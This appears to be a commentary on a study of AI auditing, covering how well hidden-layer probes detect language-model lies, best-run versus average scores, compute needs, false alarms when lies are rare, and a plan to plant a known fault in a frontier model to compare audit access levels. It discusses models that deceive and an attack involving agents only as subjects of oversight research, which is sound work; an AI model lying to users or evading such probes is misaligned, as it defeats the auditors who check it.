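Goyal and colleagues did not test a closed frontier model. Two of their tasks used classifiers with five inputs, and the third used language models that were well behind the frontier by November 2026. The study also left out much of what examiners negotiate over, including weights, training data, logs and time. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack, for instance, had agents' raw reasoning but could not query the main model involved. The curves can't show how much querying it would have helped them.

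The plotted curves also slightly overstate how well an auditor would do. The researchers ran each combination 64 times with different random choices, and the curves show the best run. A real auditor gets one attempt and would usually do worse. For example, with 3,000 transcripts, reply text and a small probe, the average scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.91 across the four language models, while the best runs ranged from 0.81 to 0.93. The comparison between 0.90, 0.92 and 0.98 is unaffected because those figures are averages over all 64 runs.

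Governments should be careful with the finding that computing power matters little for detecting lies. It means that an auditor doesn't need a large probe. Producing the probe's data also took little computing power, since extracting the hidden layers for about 20,800 transcripts took 2.4 hours on a single graphics processor. But these experiments don't justify giving less computing power to a tester who wants to know whether a model can take over a company network, because that tester has to run the model for hours at a time, over and over.

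A high AUROC can also make a probe seem more useful than it is. About half of the test replies were lies, but lies may be rare in ordinary use. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is a lie, the probe's AUROC is 0.98, and its scores for lies and for honest replies follow bell curves of equal width. Out of 100,000 replies, the probe could catch 93 of the 100 lies while wrongly flagging about 7,300 honest replies. A regulator could use the flagged replies to decide where to look next, but not as proof that a developer had released a deceptive model.

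To find the exchange rates for a frontier model, researchers would need deep access to it at least once. They could get this as an embedded team, or the European AI Office could use its power to ask for the weights. The researchers would plant a known fault in a copy of the model and measure how often auditors find it with full access, and then with less. If auditors who could see one hidden layer and make a few thousand queries found the fault nearly as often as auditors with the weights, the developer would have a good argument for withholding the weights in later audits of that kind. Researchers would have to repeat the test as models change, since even four fairly similar language models gave such different rates.
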